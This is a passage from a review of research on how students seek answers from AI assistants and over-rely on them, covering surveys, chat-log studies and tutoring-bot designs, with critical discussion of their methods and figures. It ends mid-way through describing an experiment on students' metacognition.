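# Answer-seeking and over-reliance in students' use of AI assistants, and how framing and restrictions change them

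## Asking for help and asking for answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are programs that reply to typed questions in ordinary language. The public has had them since late 2022, and in countries with good surveys, most secondary-school and university students now use them for schoolwork. They can explain a topic, check a student's reasoning or write a complete solution to hand in. Teachers and researchers worry mainly about students who go straight for the complete solution, because those students miss the practice the exercise was meant to give them.

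A student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 might correctly expand the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, then move the 2x across without changing its sign. This gives 5x − 12 = 5 and x = 3.4, which does not fit the original equation. If the student asks an AI assistant "What is the answer?", it returns x = 17, usually with the working, and the student only has to write it down. If the student instead asks "Why does my second step fail?", a good reply explains that 2x has to be subtracted from both sides. The student still has to redo the line, reach x = 17 and check that it makes both sides equal 39. Before asking this question, the student also had to try the problem, notice that 3.4 was wrong and trace the error to one line.

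A student's request is only a clue to what help the student will get and how the student will use it. A general-purpose assistant may answer a question about the second step of a solution by printing the whole corrected solution, and a student who asked for the answer may read the working closely and learn from it.

### What the terms mean

Answer-seeking means asking the assistant for a finished solution instead of help towards finding one. It is a kind of request, so anyone who can read the chat can look for it. Over-reliance is a judgement about a pattern of use: the student uses the assistant so much, or so uncritically, that they skip work that learning requires or accept wrong output. A student who spends forty minutes on an equation, gives up and asks for the answer is answer-seeking but shows little sign of over-reliance. A student who has the assistant confirm every line before writing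 the next may never ask for a solution and still learn very little about checking. Accepting wrong output is easier to detect than skipping work. Kontorovich and Wallach (2026), in *What the submission does not show*, describe an earlier study by Noster and colleagues in which eleven future teachers solved four mathematical tasks with ChatGPT and often handed in its answers, including incorrect ones.

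Cognitive offloading, a broader idea from psychology, means using an outside tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task demands. Risko and Gilbert, whose 2016 account most later work cites, treat it as neutral and often sensible, because relieving memory of one demand frees it for another. A calculator in a physics lesson leaves the student more attention for the physics, but in a lesson on long division it does the work the student is supposed to be learning.

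Copying, which means handing in the assistant's text with little or no change, can look like plain answer-seeking even when the student also used the assistant to understand the problem. Kontorovich and Wallach followed 23 first-year students through a linear algebra course, including one they call Hanna. One homework problem asked whether every square matrix is the sum of an upper triangular matrix (only zeros below the diagonal) and a lower triangular one (only zeros above it). Hanna's submission differed only slightly from the assistant's solution. In her chat, though, she had asked what a term in the problem meant, picked out another unfamiliar term in the explanation, and then proposed her own conjecture for the assistant to check. A teacher marking the submission would not have seen any of this. Neither the chat nor the submission shows whether she could have written the proof alone.

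Cheating means breaking a rule about how students must do the work, so none of these words is a synonym for it. The rules also differ between classrooms. Hanna's course encouraged students to use assistants, so her copying broke no rule. At a school that bans AI, a student who asks an assistant why the second step fails is, strictly speaking, cheating, even though this is roughly what a tutor would hope a student would do. Many students don't know what rules apply to them. In a survey of American teenagers for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 23% said their school bans AI and 35% did not know or did not understand its rules. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 12% of British undergraduates had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work and 15% thought it acceptable to do so.

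This uncertainty also affects how to read counts of cheating. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that 59% of American teenagers think students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. The figure reflects teenagers' impressions of what their classmates do, and two teenagers may have quite different acts in mind.

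### Help-seeking before chatbots

In 1981 the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished executive help-seeking, in which learners ask the helper to do the work, from instrumental help-seeking, in which they ask for what they need to do it themselves. Asking "What is the answer?" is executive, while asking why a step failed is instrumental. Because instrumental help-seeking leads towards independence, teachers have no reason to discourage help-seeking as such. Kontorovich and Wallach point out that an AI assistant returns text a student can submit as it stands, which the teachers and classmates in the original theory generally did not provide.

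Tutoring software gave researchers a detailed record of executive help-seeking well before ChatGPT. These programs set a problem, followed the student's steps and offered hints on request. The hints began with a general reminder and ended with the answer to the step. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger found students clicking quickly through the early hints to get to the last one. Ryan Baker and colleagues treated this as a form of "gaming the system", meaning getting through the software by exploiting how it works instead of learning the material. Another form is guessing rapidly until the program accepts an answer.

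Gaming was common. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026), which connects this older research with present-day chatbots, cites a 2024 analysis in which 94% of students gamed the system. The figure counts students, not how much of their work involved gaming, but such a high share is hard to blame on a few lazy students. Chatbots have mostly removed the clicking. With one request, a student can now get a whole solution in nearly any school subject from a program that nobody designed around the exercise.

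If the designers of tutoring software had deleted the last hint, some students would have been stuck for the rest of the lesson. Koedinger and Aleven called this the assistance dilemma in 2007. Too much help prevents the effort that produces learning, and too little leaves students frustrated and unable to progress. The right amount depends on the student. Someone who has never multiplied out a bracket can't use a hint like "look at your signs" and may well be best served by a complete worked example, but the same example would take away useful practice from someone who has solved ten such equations. The dilemma applies to every attempt to make an assistant hint instead of answer, because an assistant that withholds solutions from everyone also withholds them from beginners who may need them.

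Robert Bjork, a memory researcher, provided the usual explanation for why effort matters even when the student ends up looking at the same correct solution. He introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow learners down during practice but improve what they can do later. Standard examples are spreading practice over several days instead of one evening and trying to recall a method before looking it up. The learner has to be able to overcome the difficulty, so an exercise far beyond the student's ability doesn't qualify.

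Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguish two properties of a memory: retrieval strength, or how easily it comes to mind now, and storage strength, or how well established it is. According to Kobler and colleagues, the Bjorks argue that students confuse the two and so choose study methods that feel comfortable but work badly. Someone reading a five-line solution to an equation finds every line obvious because the line above is still on the screen, but that ease is a poor guide to what they will remember next week. In 2005, Koriat and Robert Bjork likewise found that learners were strongly overconfident about material that felt fluent. This research on memory and practice predates chatbots. It gives a reason to expect harm from easy answers, but it cannot show how large the harm is or whether it occurs with a given assistant.

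### What a score with the assistant can tell

Assisted performance is how well a student does with the assistant available, and unassisted performance is how well the same student does after losing access to it. Homework marks used to give a teacher some evidence about the student, since the student, or sometimes a parent, had to do the work. When an assistant is available, the mark measures the student and the assistant together, so a student who cannot multiply out a bracket can still hand in the correct answer to an equation that requires it.

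The two kinds of performance can move in opposite directions. In a Turkish field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor did better than a control group during practice but worse in the later exam, which they took without it. Among Chinese pupils, the highest homework scorers now tend to do worse in exams, according to an Economist summary in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026). A fair test of learning must therefore use problems of the same kind and be taken without the assistant, preferably a few days after practice. The Bjorks' account of retrieval strength suggests that a quiz straight after practice can overstate how much a student will remember.

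For some skills, it is reasonable to measure assisted performance, since these students may have assistants for the rest of their working lives. This is less suitable for the knowledge a person needs to notice an assistant's mistakes, such as the ChatGPT errors that the future teachers submitted. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities use both AI-free assessments and assessments that expect students to use AI, which would at least measure the two kinds of performance separately.

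Researchers study this in three main ways, which answer different questions. In a randomised trial, chance decides which students get an assistant, or which version of it. With enough students, the groups start out alike on average in ability and motivation, so a clear difference in later test scores is an effect of the assistant. Only a trial supports that kind of claim with much confidence, but it does so only for the students, software and number of weeks it covered. Kobler and colleagues complain that controlled studies tend to recruit motivated volunteers, when the students who matter most may be exhausted and facing a deadline. A final test score also doesn't show what students did during the trial.

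In a log study, researchers read or classify the messages that students actually sent, which is how Kontorovich and Wallach could see Hanna's questions. Logs from ordinary courses also record students' normal work, including work under deadlines. They omit anything outside the chat, such as rough working on paper or a second chatbot on the student's phone. A log study can find that students who asked for answers later scored lower, but this doesn't show that asking caused the lower scores, because the students chose how to use the assistant and weaker students may ask for more answers.

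Surveys reach far more people and are the only practical way to estimate how many students use assistants in a whole country. But they depend on memory and honesty, and they measure learning poorly, for the reason the Bjorks give. Kobler and colleagues found that nine of ten recent computational-linguistics papers that tested educational chatbots with real students relied on satisfaction surveys and self-reported gains. Their own chat logs, from Sydney and elsewhere, showed students pasting in assignment questions, which satisfaction ratings would not capture.

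Survey associations are also easy to mistake for causal effects. PISA is the OECD's test of 15-year-olds across 91 countries and economies. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that students who did not use AI for particular tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting, scored about 20 points higher in science than those who did, a gap it equates to around a year of schooling. But *Student school life and beyond*, the OECD chapter that analyses the result, warns that the gap may reflect which students use AI and how they use it. Students who used AI weekly, more generally to help them learn, scored about the same as non-users once the analysts accounted for social background.

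### How many students use assistants

The most recent national figure for American schools comes from a survey that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out for Common Sense Media in April and May 2026. Of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 70% said they use AI tools for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) discloses that makers of some of the products its AI institute evaluates help fund the institute, though this is no obvious reason to doubt a simple count of users.

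Pew's figure is lower. In September and October 2025, McClain and colleagues found that 54% of 1,458 teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Some of the gap may be due to growth in use between the surveys, but the questions also differed. Pew asked about chatbots, while Common Sense Media used a wider definition of AI tools that includes writing assistants such as Grammarly. Heavy use was much rarer in the Pew data: 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some, 23% did a little, and 45% did not use one for schoolwork. Pew also found that 43% had used a chatbot for help solving a maths problem, which could include both of the questions about the equation.

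Across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, 46% of 15-year-olds use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to OECD figures from the 2025 tests. OECD analysts also report that about one in five use AI for schoolwork almost daily, while 14% never or almost never do. In Germany, the Medienpädagogischer Forschungsverbund Südwest surveyed 1,200 people aged 12 to 19 between May and July 2026. EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026) reports that 92% had used AI and three-quarters of those had used it for homework or learning. That is 69% of the whole sample, close to the American figure of 70%.

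In December 2025, Stephenson and Armstrong of the Higher Education Policy Institute surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates at British universities. Kortext, a company that sells an AI study tool, sponsored the survey. It found that 94% of students used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The most common use was having an assistant explain concepts, at 61%. Only 12% had pasted AI text straight into their work, but that was up from 3% in 2024.

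Overall rates of use are therefore a poor measure of answer-seeking. Of these surveys, the one from Common Sense Media comes closest to measuring it. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 63% said they get an answer from it in at least one of three ways: 35% then correct or improve the answer using what they know, 31% reword it to sound like themselves, and 25% (about one in six of all American teenagers) use it as it is. But 77% of users also get help without direct answers, for instance by having the assistant check work they have finished. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users must do both. The teenagers ticked every use that applied to them, so someone who copied one answer is counted the same as someone who copies answers every night.

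## How answer-seeking is measured in students' chats

Chat logs record what students asked, but researchers have to decide which requests count as answer-seeking, and that depends on the assignment. "How do I sort a list in Python?" is a request for the answer if the assignment is to write a sorting program, but an ordinary question if it is about climate data. People would need months to read tens of thousands of messages this carefully, so researchers tend to define categories, label a few hundred conversations by hand, and have a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, label the rest.

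Kobler and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, measured answer-seeking in 500 conversations containing 12,650 messages, with 100 conversations from each of five tools used in four university courses. Four of the tools were optional, and their designers had limited how they could help. DrMattTabolism and DrNucleicAlice each covered half of a biochemistry course, mainly through guiding questions. MEDS2004 took medical-science students through past exam questions, and OLiMent had data-science students reflect on their progress. The remaining 100 conversations came from StudyChat, a public collection that McNichols, Ikram and Lan describe in *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025). It records students in an artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who used an assistant with no teaching instructions, only the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

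### Six scores for a conversation

The Sydney researchers' learning orientation index concerns what students ask for. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, labels each student message as exploratory or solution-seeking and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1. Exploratory messages include how and why questions, what-if questions and attempts to connect two ideas. Solution-seeking messages include requests for a direct answer, a formula, a template or code. The index is a weighted share:

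learning orientation = summed confidence of the exploratory messages ÷ summed confidence of all the student's messages

In one real conversation, a student asked how to convert glycerol into glucose, then asked for example exam questions on metabolism. The model classified the first message as exploratory with confidence 0.66 and the second as solution-seeking with confidence 0.86, so the conversation scores 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.86) = 0.43. A score near 1 means mostly exploration, and a score near 0 means mostly requests for solutions. The solution-seeking label fits the second message poorly, because the student wanted questions to practise on, which is close to the opposite of wanting the answers.

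The scaffolding resistance score concerns what students do when the assistant offers partial help, such as a hint or a leading question. The model finds each such attempt and then judges the student's next message. Asking outright for the answer counts as resisting, and carrying on as if the hint had not appeared counts as bypassing:

scaffolding resistance = (resisted hints + 0.5 × bypassed hints) ÷ all hints

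Imagine a student working through a sheet of equations like 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 with an assistant that offers ten hints along the way. The student acts on five of them, for instance by subtracting 2x from both sides after the assistant asks how to clear it from the right. Twice the student writes "just tell me x". Three times the student ignores the hint and types in the next equation. The score is (2 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 10 = 0.35. A student who never demanded an answer but ignored seven of the ten hints would also score 0.35, so the number can't tell a teacher which of these students is in the room. (In the full version of the score, a reply that partly engages with the hint adds 0.25.)

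Conversational engagement gives the most weight, 40%, to the length of the chat. The other 60% reflects how often the student follows up on a reply, refers back to earlier messages or acknowledges an answer with something like "I see". Assignment dependency is based on signs of set homework, such as numbered questions and words like "calculate". A crisis indicator checks whether students' busiest weeks have more urgent wording, blunter requests and more messages after midnight than their ordinary weeks. Usage concentration measures how unevenly use spreads over the semester. Its largest component is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if use is the same every week and close to 1 if nearly all of it falls in one week.

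Kobler and colleagues chose all the weights from their own teaching experience because they had no learning results to tune them against. To check GPT-5's labels, one of them rated 248 conversations by hand and another rated 100 of the same ones. The two raters agreed 59% of the time when sorting conversations as answer-seeking, mixed or exploratory. GPT-5 matched the human category 72% of the time when it judged message by message, but only 19% of the time when it gave one verdict on the whole conversation. Asking a model for a single verdict on whether a student was learning in a chat may therefore be unreliable. Because both raters were members of the team, the check shows that the model can apply the team's idea of answer-seeking, which other teachers may not share.

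### What the Sydney researchers found

GPT-5's labels made 92.0% of the StudyChat conversations answer-seeking, 6.0% mixed and 2.0% exploratory. On the four constrained tools taken together, 66.5% were answer-seeking, 18.0% mixed and 15.5% exploratory. The average scores for each tool, all on a scale from 0 to 1, vary a good deal more than that summary suggests:

| Tool | Learning orientation | Scaffolding resistance | Engagement | Usage concentration |
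|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrMattTabolism | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| DrNucleicAlice | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| MEDS2004 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| OLiMent | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| StudyChat | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.39 |

StudyChat showed high engagement but low learning orientation. The two can occur together because a student who collects twenty answers in a row and thanks the assistant for some of them will score well on engagement.

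Resistance to hints was almost identical on the two kinds of platform, at 0.227 for the constrained tools and 0.223 for StudyChat. Kobler and colleagues also report that students ignored guidance (49.0%), reworded their question to get round it (20.8%) or asked directly for the answer (18.3%). These percentages almost certainly describe only the cases where students avoided hints, because the model had to name a strategy only when a student resisted or bypassed one. If they were shares of all hints, average resistance would be above 0.5. An average of 0.22 means that students refused or ignored at most about 45% of hints, so in a typical conversation they engaged at least partly with more than half. That is much less avoidance than the paper's phrase "systematically avoided" suggests.

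Students used the optional tools mostly before exams. A single exam week accounted for 59.7% of the semester's use of DrNucleicAlice, and the busiest week for 54.2% of the use of MEDS2004 and 41.1% of the use of OLiMent. During assessment periods, messages became 36% to 96% shorter, depending on the course, and signs of panic rose by 1% to 19%. Overall crisis scores were still low, at 0.13 to 0.20 in the paper's text and 0.19 to 0.24 in one of its charts.

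Students' use of StudyChat was spread much more evenly over time. The Amherst course had seven programming assignments over 15 weeks, which gave students a reason to open the assistant in most weeks. Kobler and colleagues instead attribute the even use to StudyChat's integration into the course, arguing that students use an optional tool for emergencies and an integrated one regularly. But StudyChat was optional too. McNichols and colleagues encouraged students to use it however they liked and told them that their approach would not affect their grades. Kobler and colleagues also accept that heavy use just before an exam may be sensible revision.

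The two biochemistry bots come closest to a comparison of designs, because the same students used both. DrMattTabolism asked guiding questions but gave the answer when a student pressed for it. DrNucleicAlice asked one question at a time and explained only if hints had failed. Conversations averaged 9.0 messages with DrMattTabolism and 14.5 with DrNucleicAlice, and student resistance was about twice as high with DrNucleicAlice (0.326 against 0.156). The stricter bot may have caused the difference, but it also came later in the semester, covered different material and was used mostly in an exam week, when students had the least patience for questions. Learning orientation was slightly higher with the stricter bot, so the greater resistance did not come with fewer exploratory questions.

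To test whether satisfaction ratings reflect answer-seeking, the Sydney group used RECIPE4U, a set of chats in which students on Korean university English-writing courses had rated ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 5. In 100 of these conversations, the correlation between satisfaction and learning orientation was −0.02, so students seem to have been about as satisfied when collecting answers as when exploring. With a sample that small, a weak relationship in either direction remains possible, but a strong one looks unlikely.

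### How much weight the 92% can bear

The gap between 92.0% and 66.5% can't be read as the effect of removing restrictions, because students weren't assigned to one kind of assistant or the other. The StudyChat students were writing programs for marks in the United States, while the others were studying biochemistry, medicine or data science with tools built for revision and reflection. Any of those differences could change what students ask for. The definition also makes the programmers look more solution-seeking, because it counts requests for code and their assignments required code. The constrained tools also differ more from each other than from StudyChat. MEDS2004 had a learning orientation of 0.13, lower than the unrestricted assistant's, even though its students were testing themselves on past papers, as the designers intended.

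Kobler and colleagues go further, claiming that how a course deploys an assistant is the strongest predictor of how students use it, ahead of the assistant's design or students' preferences. Their comparison can't support this ranking because the five tools differed in all these respects at once, and the researchers didn't measure students' preferences directly.

The sample also makes the percentages hard to apply to ordinary use. Kobler and colleagues drew conversations from four length bands, from 4–10 messages to more than 50, to represent each band. Their conversations averaged 25 messages, while the median conversation in the full StudyChat collection has eight, four from the student and four replies. The four-message minimum also excluded every chat in which a student asked one thing and left, and many of those were presumably requests for an answer.

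StudyChat classified the same course's messages quite differently. McNichols and colleagues collected 2,214 conversations from 203 of the course's 295 students and had GPT-4.1 assign a type to each of the 16,851 student messages. Conceptual questions were the most common type (31%), followed by requests to write code or text (26%), context such as an error message or the assignment's instructions (18%), and questions about the assignment or code at hand (17%). Much of the disagreement must come from the categories. Asking how a Python library works is a conceptual question in the Amherst scheme, but GPT-5 could easily classify it as a request for a specific answer under the Sydney instructions.

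If answer-seeking means asking for a finished solution, the 26% of messages that were writing requests is probably the better starting point. It's a rough measure and may be too high, because writing requests include summaries and conversions, and some may have concerned a single line of code. But a larger share of conversations will contain at least one writing request.

These labels are not very reliable either. On messages not used to develop the scheme, human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the model agreed with them about as well. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports the model's agreement with people as 0.74, but in the original paper that figure is the agreement among human annotators on the development messages. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) also uses the StudyChat conversations.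 The results of all these papers therefore come from the same 203 students, who knew that the university was recording them, and similar findings in two of the papers would not be independent confirmation.

Homework copying was the hardest thing to detect. Kobler and colleagues write in their abstract that students ask for solutions to "verbatim assignment questions" when an assistant is integrated into the course. Yet they conclude in their results section that students rarely paste in assignment text, and human raters found no assignment dependency in 198 of 245 conversations (81%). The two statements could both be true if most of the other 47 conversations came from StudyChat, which supplied about 50 of the hand-rated conversations. Readers can't check this because the paper gives a separate figure from the human ratings only for MEDS2004.

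The automatic version failed to match the human ratings. On a five-point scale of assignment dependency, the language models' ratings averaged 3.00 and the human ones 1.49. For MEDS2004, the automatic methods flagged 72% of conversations as assignment-related, while the human raters flagged 7%. The software does not reliably distinguish students practising on past exam questions from students copying homework, so a university that used such a detector to find cheats would accuse many students who were revising.

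The Sydney study includes no test scores, so it can't be used to tell whether the students classed as answer-seeking learned less. StudyChat includes scores from three exams that students took without the assistant. In their abstract, McNichols and colleagues report that students who asked for conceptual and coding help tended to do better, and that those who had the assistant write their reports did worse in exams. The evidence for this is weak. In autumn 2024, students who mainly asked about programming concepts averaged 89 in the exams, compared with 83.8 for a group that also had the assistant write reports, but knowing a student's group did not significantly improve predictions based on earlier marks.

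McNichols and colleagues also tested whether the count of each message type predicted each mark, and found 20 statistically significant links. They could have run as many as 702 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, that many would produce about 35 significant links by chance alone, so it would be unwise to base teaching advice on any of the 20. On the first exam of spring 2025, the heaviest tenth of users averaged 88.1% and the lightest tenth 77.8%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, so heavy use alone was not a warning sign.

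### Coding the request and the use of the reply separately

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded students' chats and the edits students made to their work. They coded how students asked separately from what students did with the reply, giving each one of three grades.

- **Passive.** In asking, the student only signals a need for help, for instance by pasting in the instructions or writing "give me the code". In using the reply, the student pastes it, retypes it or reads it and moves on.
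- **Active.** The student asks about something specific, such as what a particular command does. With the reply, the student corrects existing work, customises the code or asks for clarification.
- **Constructive.** The student decides what form the help should take, such as a hint or an example without the full code. With the reply, the student experiments or writes an independent version.

Three grades of asking and three grades of using combine into nine patterns. The unit of analysis is a stretch of chat and editing about one piece of knowledge, so a student can move between patterns within an hour. Passive asking resembles what Nelson-Le Gall called executive help-seeking, but her distinction doesn't cover use, which is graded separately here.

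Jin and colleagues tried the framework in a university web-programming course. Students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list with Vue.js, a toolkit for making web pages, with help from a chatbot running GPT-4o-mini. They took the same ten-question test before and after the exercise. The logs of 79 students contained 427 stretches of work.

In 44% of these stretches, the student was passive in both asking and using. The simplest form, pasting the exercise's instructions into the chat and the reply into the program, occurred 46 times. But in 46% of stretches the grades for asking and using differed, so a measure of requests alone would have misjudged what students were doing nearly half the time. One student, for example, kept submitting the task instructions word for word but then wrote the code independently from the replies. Better questions were only weakly associated with better use of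 the answers (0.09 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect ordering). Students were about as passive with material they had got right on the first test as with material they had not. Students who were passive in both asking and using during one stretch usually remained so in the next.

The 44% may well be too low. Jin and colleagues excluded eleven chat logs because the students had copied code from an outside source, presumably another chatbot. Those students were probably among the most reliant in the class. The exercise also led students through six small steps, and its chatbot was instructed not to give them the code at once. None of the 79 students asked for the entire program.

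Results from the framework tentatively suggest that how students use a reply matters more for learning than how they ask for it. With earlier scores held constant, each stretch in which a student asked passively but used the reply constructively was associated with 0.37 more points out of ten on the final test. Each stretch in which a student asked a specific question but used the reply passively was associated with 0.62 fewer points. If this holds up, teaching students to write better questions would help little unless they also used the answers constructively.

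There are good reasons for the caution. The other seven patterns had no detectable relationship with the final score, including the most common one, passive in both respects, at −0.02. If passive use harmed learning, that pattern should also be linked to lower scores. A student who asked what a command does, understood the reply and moved on would also count as passive in use, which seems harsh. The final test came minutes after the exercise, and the average mark was 9 out of 10, which left little room for higher scores. Jin and colleagues say they have no strong statistical evidence linking the patterns to learning gains.

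Their framework was easier to automate than the search for copied homework. The best language models achieved F1 scores of 0.81 for spotting passive requests and 0.76 for spotting passive use. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Edit logs help with spotting passive use, because a large paste straight after a reply is a fairly unambiguous sign of it.

### Following the assistant's advice in a quiz

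Over-reliance also includes accepting wrong output, which none of these scores tests directly. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 315 conversations between 182 Johns Hopkins University students and GPT-4, each about one quiz problem in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. The researchers coded each conversation yes or no on whether the assistant's reply was correct, whether it was relevant to what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. This gives twelve possible combinations rather than sixteen, because the scheme treats every wrong reply as irrelevant.

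In the most common outcome, seen in 66 conversations (21%), the student followed correct and relevant advice but still got the problem wrong. In almost as many (65), the student followed such advice and got the problem right. For example, two students asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and the assistant correctly told both to divide the heat by the temperature. One divided by 293 and got the right answer, while the other divided by 20, apparently using degrees Celsius instead of kelvins. In another 46 conversations, students ignored good advice and got the problem wrong.

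Zheng and colleagues conclude that reliance was low. Students followed the advice in about 52% of conversations and rarely pasted the quiz question verbatim, generally paraphrasing it or asking something else. But they were poor at telling good advice from bad. By the paper's counts, they followed 131 of 212 correct and relevant replies (62%) and 30 of 56 wrong ones (54%), which is a small difference if they were thinking critically about what they read.

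These counts also call for caution, because students who followed wrong advice reached the right answer more often (57%) than those who followed correct and relevant advice (50%). Chance may explain part of this, since only 30 conversations are involved, but mislabelling is also a plausible cause. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labelled whether the advice was correct and relevant and whether students followed it. Its labels agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, in a check that used fewer than 30 conversations. The researchers also present the entropy mistake as a case of a student following advice, although their own explanation says the student did not follow it.

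The setting would have kept reliance down anyway. Students took the quizzes in autumn 2023, when many had hardly used ChatGPT, and the assistant had just replaced the human peer leaders they had known for the first eight weeks of sessions. Nearly half of the 182 students consulted it about only one problem. Three years later, students have far more practice with assistants, and the assistants are far better, so the 52% is a poor guide to what students do now.

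### Anthropic's study of student conversations

The largest log study is a report on university students published on 8 April 2025 by Anthropic, which sells its own AI assistant, Claude. The study started from a million conversations by people with university email addresses. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, filtering left 574,740 academic conversations from an 18-day period.

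Anthropic sorted students' conversations by whether the student wanted to solve a problem or produce something, such as an essay, and by whether the student sought the result directly or worked towards it in a dialogue. Each of the four combinations made up between 23% and 29% of conversations, and the two direct ones together made up 47%.

That is about half of the 92% for StudyChat, even though Anthropic's data also came disproportionately from computing students, who accounted for well over a third of the use but only 5.4% of American students. Business, healthcare and humanities students were scarce, as an article in Communications of the ACM notes. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic calls a chat "direct" when it has little back-and-forth, so a student who extracts a full solution over fifteen messages could count as collaborative for Anthropic and as answer-seeking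 in Sydney.

Anthropic's report, as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), similarly says that many direct conversations serve legitimate learning and that students can hand over their thinking in collaborative ones too. The 47% therefore measures conversational style in a very large sample of early adopters. It doesn't estimate how many students cheat or fail to learn, because nobody linked the conversations to assignments or marks.

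Outsiders also had no say in the study's questions. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that AI laboratories' analyses often address the laboratories' own questions instead of those of outside researchers, and describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a later report in the same series as the student study, covered users in general and bears more directly on over-reliance. It found that people were less likely to check facts or question Claude's reasoning when the conversation produced a finished piece of work.

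## Why students ask for answers, and which students do so most

Chat logs seldom record why a student asked for an answer, so researchers have asked students for their reasons and run experiments on how students behave during and after getting help. Students mostly cite deadlines and marks. The experiments test for causes students may not notice, such as misplaced confidence or less patience with hard problems.

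### Deadlines and marks

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, interviewed 16 computer science students in China and went through 50 of their recent chats with them, asking what they had copied and why. Five of the students had used an assistant to solve course quizzes. Four of these said that near a deadline they copy the answers and don't look at them again. But all five said they prefer to understand the solution when they have time, partly because their exams are closed-book and partly because the assistant may be wrong. One of them also said that he studies a quiz if it is linked to an exam, and otherwise "I just copy the answer".

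Efficiency was also the main reason students gave for having an assistant write essays and lab reports. Ten students gave this reason, three thought the assistant wrote better than they did, and two wanted to think as little as possible. On programming projects, six of nine students copied the assistant's code, ran it, pasted any error message back into the chat and repeated this until the program worked.

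A sample of sixteen volunteers, nine of them postgraduates, can't show how common any of this is. But the same students described copying some quizzes and studying others, so answer-seeking seems to depend at least partly on the situation and not only on the kind of student.

Students give similar reasons in larger surveys. Packback, which sells teaching software to colleges, surveyed nearly 700 American college students in January 2026. Those who used AI as a shortcut blamed lack of time (46%), not knowing enough about the topic (43%) and lack of interest (42%). According to Gallup, large majorities of American college students who use AI at least monthly say that saving time and getting better grades are important reasons for using it.

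SSB Crack News' *Inside Higher Ed Survey Reveals Student Perspectives on Generative AI* (2025) reports that when students were asked why other students misuse AI, the top answer was pressure to perform (37%), followed by lack of time (27%). Only 6% blamed unclear rules. These answers are guesses about classmates. In what appears to be the same survey, Republic World's *Students See AI as Helpful but Fear It Weakens Thinking Skills* reports that adult learners, who often have jobs and families, were especially likely to mention time.

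Marking can make the time problem worse. University of Colorado Boulder's *Why Do Students Engage in Academic Misconduct?* argues that when marks go to polished final work instead of drafts or documented working, students see little reward for persisting when they struggle. If a worksheet gives credit only for the answer x = 17, a student who copies it in ten seconds gets the same mark as one who spends twenty minutes finding the sign error. This account is plausible and fits what the quiz-copying student said, but neither the interviews nor the surveys tested whether changing how students are marked changes what they request.

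### When asking for the answer is reasonable

When a student has three assignments due tomorrow, copying a worksheet that carries few marks and covers familiar material may free an hour for an essay that will teach the student more. This is sensible cognitive offloading, and some students seem to choose what to offload. One first-year student told Lin and colleagues that he copied the code for loading data into a machine-learning project but wrote the code that prepared the data and trained the model himself.

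Teachers don't always object either. Lin and colleagues showed six computer science instructors a written account of what the students did. Five opposed handing in generated essays, even edited ones, because students would miss practice in gathering and organising material. The sixth accepts them if students also submit their prompts and explain the assistant's role, because they think a student who hasn't understood the assignment can't prompt well enough to get a good essay. Another instructor forbids copied code in courses on a programming language but encourages it in software engineering, where writing code is only part of what students learn.

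The instructors were generally lenient about large projects, partly because they believed that no assistant could build one in a single attempt. Current assistants are much more capable of this, so the same leniency may now let students skip far more of the work.

The case for copying under pressure is strongest for an occasional task that the student could already do. It is weaker if the student is under pressure every week, and it depends on the student knowing which practice they can safely skip.

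### Misjudging what one has learned

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking, such as judging how well one has learned something. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested whether an AI assistant disturbs this monitoring. In the study, 342 undergraduates at one Chinese university answered 24 multiple-choice problems on reasoning, reading data and judging sources. For each problem, they first chose an answer alone and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One randomly assigned group then gave a final answer without help. A second group could exchange up to three messages with ChatGPT before giving a final answer. A third had the same option but also had to answer three short questions, including what would make them reject ChatGPT's recommendation.

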